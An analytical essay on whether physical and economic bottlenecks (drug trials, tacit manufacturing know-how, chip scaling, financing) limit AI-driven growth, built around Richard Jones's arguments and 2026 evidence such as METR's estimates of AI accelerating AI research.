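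Companies have known for years that better disease models would be valuable, and Scannell argues that they have not built them partly for economic reasons. A company can patent a molecule, but once it publishes early trial results, competitors learn which target its better model picked out and can go after the same one. Academics earn little credit for checking whether a mouse resembles a patient. This helps Jones explain why drug companies became less productive despite their patents and public support, since the patents protected the product but not the knowledge that the industry most needed.

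AI could still ease this bottleneck. Scannell is enthusiastic about firms that start from human data and a realistic model of the disease, then use AI to get more out of both. Koller hopes that better measurements will identify the patients most likely to respond, so that trials can be smaller and fail sooner. Even with unlimited computing power, some delay would remain, because a trial in a slow disease has to wait for the disease to progress.

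### Altman's robots and TSMC's engineers

Jones's *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* (2025) responds to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had suggested that people might build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. In Altman's scenario, those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres, making progress much faster.

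Jones finds this "profoundly unimaginative". Engineers automate a chemical plant by designing it so that nobody has to open the valves or stir the tanks, not by having a humanoid robot do it. In advanced chip factories, a silicon wafer passes through hundreds of steps without a human touching it, and the robots that carry it run on wheels. If Altman only means that automation makes machinery cheaper, which then makes more automation affordable, Jones agrees, but says this is an old process that has little to do with language models.

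His second objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. The knowledge needed to build an advanced factory is not on the internet, so a language model cannot have learned it there. Much of it is held by engineers who have built and run such a factory.

Jones's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most powerful AI chips. According to its 2024 annual report, it had revenue of $90 billion and 84,000 employees, or about $1 million per employee. More than 80 per cent of employees were graduates, and more than half had a master's degree. The company spent over $23 billion a year on plant and equipment and $6 billion on R&D. It keeps much of its process knowledge as trade secrets, with a formal system for recording them and rewarding the employees who develop them. It also depends on suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose most advanced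 machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and contain lasers and mirrors from other specialist companies.

TSMC is good evidence that automation has so far changed factory work without removing the need for people. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the graduates do the kind of analysis that AI is getting better at. The trade-secret system keeps know-how away from outsiders, but it also shows that a company can write some of that know-how down. Jones expects successful manufacturers to capture data from their machines and feed it to AI. If they do, tacit knowledge would slow newcomers more than it slows TSMC.

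Altman's conclusion does not depend on humanoid robots either. In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, agrees with Jones that such robots are a poor fit for mass production. He compares a thousand general-purpose robots with a line of a thousand simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces a thousand times more for the same money. The obstacle is designing all those specialized machines, which Drexler expects AI to take over. Jones's point about legs and wheels is not an objection to this argument, but his point about tacit knowledge might be, if designing a machine that works requires experience that AI cannot get.

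### The weak-links model

The economist Charles Jones (not Richard Jones) has modeled a similar idea mathematically. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he observes that someone with a modern desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He calls such tasks weak links and gives ASML's machines as another example (Charles Jones 2026).

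The full model is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a draft paper he wrote with Christopher Tonetti. In its simplest form, the output of the economy is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task.

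Now suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive while the output of every other task stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With σ at ½, this is the same arithmetic as in the drug example, where the times of the separate steps add up. The results depend heavily on σ:

| σ | All software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) |
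|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | GDP rises 0.7% | GDP rises 14% |
| 0.5 | GDP rises 2% | GDP rises 50% |
| 0.75 | GDP rises 6% | GDP rises 238% |

Charles Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by about 19 per cent, whereas at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite. The calculation leaves out anything that displaced workers could add in other tasks, so it probably understates the gain.

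Their full simulation lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. They run it twice. If machines throughout the economy keep improving relative to people at their historical rate, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need human labour. (No real economy can have infinite income, so this means only that growth accelerates until the model stops making sense.)

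The historical estimates behind these runs are less precise than the decimals suggest. Charles Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they call this their "heroic measurement". Halving ChatGPT's estimates almost eliminates the measured advantage of machines over people in American business as a whole.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

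Bottlenecks limit growth only while they last, and AI combined with robots might remove them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in the weak-links model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks together, whereas real companies have the strongest incentive to work on their bottlenecks. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.

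In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out what would follow if AI could replace human labour generally. An economy cannot quickly produce more people, but it can build more AI systems and use the income they produce to build still more. They estimate that the computing power to match one worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, their simple model yields growth above 30 per cent a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at "about even". They also complain that many people who cite bottlenecks never say how much growth the bottlenecks would allow.

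That complaint applies to Richard Jones, who gives no such number. But their own $15,000 estimate, which covers computing and electricity, leaves out the things on which his argument is strongest, such as a robot's body and the years of practice it takes to run a chip factory. Coey's point about incentives is also weaker for drugs, where companies stood to make a fortune from better disease models and have mostly failed to produce them.

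Charles Jones and Tonetti accept that growth can explode once machines do every essential task. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do the last of those tasks, and economic theory cannot settle that.

### Evidence from 2026

AI has done best in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that month, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project (November 2026) found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. In 2023 Richard Jones described the output of language models as plausible but "derivative", which is no longer true. His explanation of AlphaFold has held up better. Mathematical problems are well posed, and proving a result doesn't require patients, a factory or a trial.

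A biological discovery in September 2026 shows how slow laboratory work can follow a fast AI search. Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, told CNN (October 2026) that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times (September 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Whoever found the system first, nobody knew by early October what it did, and finding out takes laboratory work.

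For drugs, the results so far are compatible with Scannell's view but do not yet test it well. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the FDA, the American regulator. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. It beat an existing pill, Sotyktu, in a Phase III trial, as Chu reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The "AI-discovered" label is disputed because the drug's inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Both pills also block the same protein, TYK2, so zasocitinib is a better drug for a target the industry had already found.

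Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib comes closer to testing the bottleneck, because it treats lung scarring of unknown cause. In a Phase IIa trial, the lung capacity of patients taking it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over twelve weeks, while that of patients on placebo fell by 20.3 millilitres, according to IntuitionLabs. Twelve weeks is short for a chronic disease, and larger trials have to confirm the benefit. This is the first year in which a sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase III (Santoro, 2026). If these drugs succeed much more often than others, Scannell's account will need revising.

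Robots have made more progress than Jones's remarks about humanoids might suggest. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is impressive for a proof of concept, but errors add up in a long process. If a robot succeeds 96 per cent of the time at each of twenty steps and can't notice and correct its errors, it completes all twenty only 44 per cent of the time. Picking parts is also a much narrower task than running Altman's supply chain.

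General-purpose robots may prove more useful in laboratories, where the work changes from week to week. Lee, of the robotics company Medra, told Nautilus that "a lab is not a manufacturing line." Medra's robots use the pipettes and centrifuges laboratories already have, so nobody has to redesign the equipment first. If the robots work well, they would speed up the experiments themselves, where Jones and Scannell think AI has helped least.

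For now, written advice seems to be a poor substitute for practice at the bench. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result is consistent with laboratory skill being largely tacit, although a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, now well over a year old, and did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists who already have the manual skills.

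## Computing hardware and Jones's three scenarios for AI

The computer chip is a physical bottleneck for AI, and Jones thinks people who write about AI have neglected it. In *Moore's Law, past and future*, a 2025 post on Soft Machines, he asks how much further engineers can shrink the parts of a chip and what else could keep computing power growing.

Jones distinguishes three senses of Moore's law. The strict sense concerns only the number of transistors on a chip, and it held roughly true for fifty years, partly because chip makers and their suppliers planned around it. People also use the phrase more loosely to mean that computing power grows exponentially. In its loosest sense, it means that technology in general is accelerating, an idea Jones rejects.

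### Why chips stopped improving so fast

From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, computing power doubled about every two years, so it grew about a thousandfold over ten doublings. Jones also gives the rate as 50 per cent a year, which is slightly too fast. Doubling every two years is growth of 41 per cent a year, and 50 per cent would have multiplied computing power by more than 3,000 over the same period.

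During those decades, shrinking transistors let more of them fit on each chip and made each one faster. Engineers call the second effect Dennard scaling. It ended in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer get rid of the heat.

Manufacturers still name each generation of chips after a length, such as "5 nm" (five billionths of a metre), but Jones calls these labels a marketing device because they no longer match the size of anything on the chip. He instead estimates the smallest area that a transistor can occupy:

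minimum footprint = metal pitch × contacted gate pitch.

The metal pitch is the smallest distance between neighbouring wires. The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, to the next transistor's gate. If both distances shrink by 30 per cent, each transistor takes up about half the area, so about twice as many fit in the same space.

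By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, and slightly more slowly until 2009. Manufacturers then stood part of the transistor on edge, like a fin, which kept the trend going for about another decade. Progress has clearly levelled off with the "2 nm" chips that TSMC introduced in 2025. The industry's 2023 roadmap includes one more doubling around 2031, from stacking one transistor on top of another, and no further shrinking after that.

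Jones concludes that Moore's law in the strict sense has ended. The chip analyst Dan Hutcheson, who has championed the law for more than forty years, agrees in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), but his reason is cost. The price of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors engineers can fit on it. For example, if a new process fits 20 per cent more transistors on a wafer that costs 30 per cent more, each transistor costs 8 per cent more.

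Computing power is still growing for other reasons. Jones's example is Nvidia's H100, one of the chips behind the AI boom. Smaller transistors account for only a fraction of its improvement over earlier chips. Much of the rest came from more efficient ways of storing numbers and doing the arithmetic that AI needs. Better packaging also helps, since manufacturers can now mount logic and memory chips together with fast connections between them. Jones wonders whether these methods will have diminishing returns. That seems likely for some of them, because engineers can cut a number from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, but they can't keep halving it. He does not think computing itself is near its limit, because today's chips use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than physics requires. He suspects that their success has crowded out other designs.

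### Can the supply of computing power keep up?

Companies can also get more computing power by buying more chips. Jones calls this kind of growth "fundamentally linear" and contrasts it with the exponential growth in AI's demand for computing power. He is right about the price, because a company that buys more chips pays about twice as much for twice the computing power. In the best years of Moore's law, by contrast, the same money bought twice as much every two years.

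But supply grows linearly only if spending does, and spending has grown exponentially. By Jones's own figures, capital spending on AI at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose 63 per cent, from $151 billion in 2023 to $246 billion in 2024. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in February that the four big platform companies had announced $650 billion in spending. If that is a comparable figure for 2026, spending also grew by 63 per cent a year from 2024 to 2026.

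But spending on chips can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. If that spending grew by 63 per cent a year while the economy grew by 5 per cent in cash terms, it would reach a tenth of GDP in just over three years and all of it in less than nine. Buying more chips therefore can't replace Moore's law over decades, but it has done so for several years, and AI has changed a great deal in that time.

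Shortages may slow the growth of computing power sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report sharp price rises for memory chips and warn that prices of data-centre inputs may rise further while demand exceeds production capacity. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, has training systems drawing 2 gigawatts of power in 2028, compared with the 5 gigawatts implied by the trend since 2022, and reaching 5 gigawatts by 2030. Its author expects computing power for training to grow much more slowly after that, at little more than the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. This is only one person's estimate, but it supports Jones's view of the longer run.

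Better algorithms could make up for much of the shortfall. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make AI models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, an AI developer could get nine times as much out of the same chips after two years, whereas Moore's law at its best offered a factor of two. How long this can last depends partly on whether AI can take over the research.

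### The three scenarios

In *The economic impact of AI*, published on Soft Machines in May 2025, Jones says he is "deeply uncertain" about what will happen. He mainly aims to set out what different groups assume about AI and how those assumptions influence what they do.

| | Intelligence explosion | Excel in prose | Crash and burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | AI improves the methods used to build AI, and speeds up physical technology through robots and automated laboratories | AI automates verbal reasoning as spreadsheets automated arithmetic, while physical technology still advances slowly | AI remains unreliable, and cheap rivals keep profits low |
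| Economic result | Very rapid progress, with unprecedented power for whoever gets there first | Productivity growth recovers after a delay and perhaps doubles | A bubble bursts and damages the financial system, though AI later finds useful applications |
| Who believes it | Most of Silicon Valley | Most economists and policymakers outside the AI business | Contrarians |
| What it favours | Putting all possible resources into AI | Spreading the technology, training people and continuing to fund research | Preparing for financial turbulence |

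In December 2025, Jones wrote on Soft Machines that "crash and burn" seemed to have become mainstream, since he could not open the *Financial Times* app without finding an article about an AI bubble. He also now said that "Excel in prose" treats AI as a "powerful normal technology". The phrase recalls *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" here does not mean unimportant.

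More than one of Jones's scenarios could come true. The internet changed how most businesses work, and investors still lost fortunes in the dot-com crash. AI research could likewise accelerate while productivity elsewhere hardly changes and shareholders lose their money.

### AI research is speeding up

The "intelligence explosion" scenario begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods used to build AI and the resulting systems improve them further. In May 2025 Jones thought it fair to assume that AI was already helping to improve machine-learning algorithms. There is now much better evidence for this. METR, an independent AI evaluator, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

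Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

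If the estimate of a doubling is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because their algorithms get better. If each used to account for half of the growth and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

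Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that their labour, L, and the computing power for experiments, C, matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × C).

If C stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

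Cotra's formula also implies that a shortage of chips could slow recursive self-improvement, since doubling research labour without adding chips makes progress only 41 per cent faster. But the formula may overstate how much AI can speed up progress, because it implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If experiments are a weak link in Charles Jones and Tonetti's sense, they limit progress however much labour is added. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

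OpenAI has published its own measurements. In September 2026, it said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, and that its chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. OpenAI cautioned that bottlenecks would probably make overall progress rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

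In November it followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

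Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take recursive self-improvement seriously but think most tests of it measure the wrong thing. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This matters because much of research consists of deciding what is worth trying, which OpenAI says its staff still do. The result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the experiment with better ones.

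The other part of the "intelligence explosion" scenario, rapid progress in the physical world, has advanced much less. Jones imagined automated laboratories replacing today's chips with three-dimensional assemblies of nanoscale components, which would supply the computing power for further progress. Anthropic has sped up without such new hardware. AI research may therefore go further on existing kinds of chip than the scenario suggests, while progress in medicine and manufacturing still depends on laboratories and factories.

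### Small productivity gains so far

American productivity growth picked up after 2023, and in May 2025 Jones thought it at least plausible that AI was responsible for some of this. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

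He explained the delay in July to Feng (2026) for *Has AI really raised productivity?*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said some firms have become less productive because they employ people to work out how to use AI, without much result yet. Most have not adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Storm, in *Russell's Teapot*, cites a survey in which about 80 per cent of 6,000 firms using generative AI reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment over three years. Storm treats this as evidence of a bubble, but one would also expect it if most firms were still learning to use AI.

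Furman expects American labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent some in Silicon Valley hope for. After twenty years, output per hour would be about 22 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 1.5 per cent, which is close to the "Excel in prose" scenario. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that even the recent gains were not an AI miracle, and that by his calculations American total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

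Small gains today do not rule out an intelligence explosion, because its early stages might look much the same in national statistics. Jones's list omits the possibility that Kapoor and colleagues expect, in which AI keeps improving quickly but people and organisations determine how fast society changes. In "Excel in prose", by contrast, the technology itself has important limits. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove bottlenecks as well as identify them, for example by finding out whether drug testing can be made faster.

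### Debt, profits and the risk of a crash

The technical assumptions behind "crash and burn" have held up poorly. In that scenario, language models go on stating falsehoods with confidence, and their apparent intelligence turns out to be mostly an illusion. Jones calls them "automated catechisms of cliché". By 2026, Carollo and colleagues could cite OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI models still make many mistakes, as OpenAI's own figures show, but they have become very useful where someone can check the result. Horne, who thinks AI is a bubble, admits in *The Token Bill Cometh Due* that coding agents such as Claude Code weakened the case for that view.

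Jones also imagined that competition, much of it from free open-source models, would destroy the big companies' power to set prices. So far, their revenue has grown faster each year. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. In a March 2026 poll cited by Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who used AI used open-source models. But these models are gaining ground quickly on platforms that help customers find the cheapest option, so they could still force prices down.

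The financial part of the scenario looks more plausible than it did in 2025. Feng reports that Alphabet's revenue rose strongly in its July 2026 results, but its free cash flow turned negative, which means it was spending more than its business brought in. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 total and nearly half of Evans's $650 billion figure. Morningstar also reports that the Bank warned in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing on this scale makes the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

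At the start of the year, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash "highly likely". The investment boom was still supporting global growth when the Bank issued its warning in late November.

Jones expects a crash to do serious damage because people spend more while they own overpriced shares, and cut back when that apparent wealth disappears. Furman's simulation using the Federal Reserve's economic model suggests a milder outcome for the United States. Data-centre spending is 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that goes on imports, so the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Higher share prices bring the total to 0.6 per cent. Losing both the extra spending and the share-price gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not amount to a recession.

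But in the model, a crash is roughly the boom in reverse, which leaves out lender failures because they have no equivalent in a boom. Furman's figures are therefore a better guide to an orderly end to the boom than to the financial crisis Jones describes.

Jones expects that after a crash, scientists and engineers would find uses for the leftover computers, much as later businesses used the infrastructure from the dot-com years. Chips go out of date much sooner than railways or cables, so less of the investment might remain useful. If he is right about Moore's law, today's chips should at least go out of date more slowly than earlier ones did.
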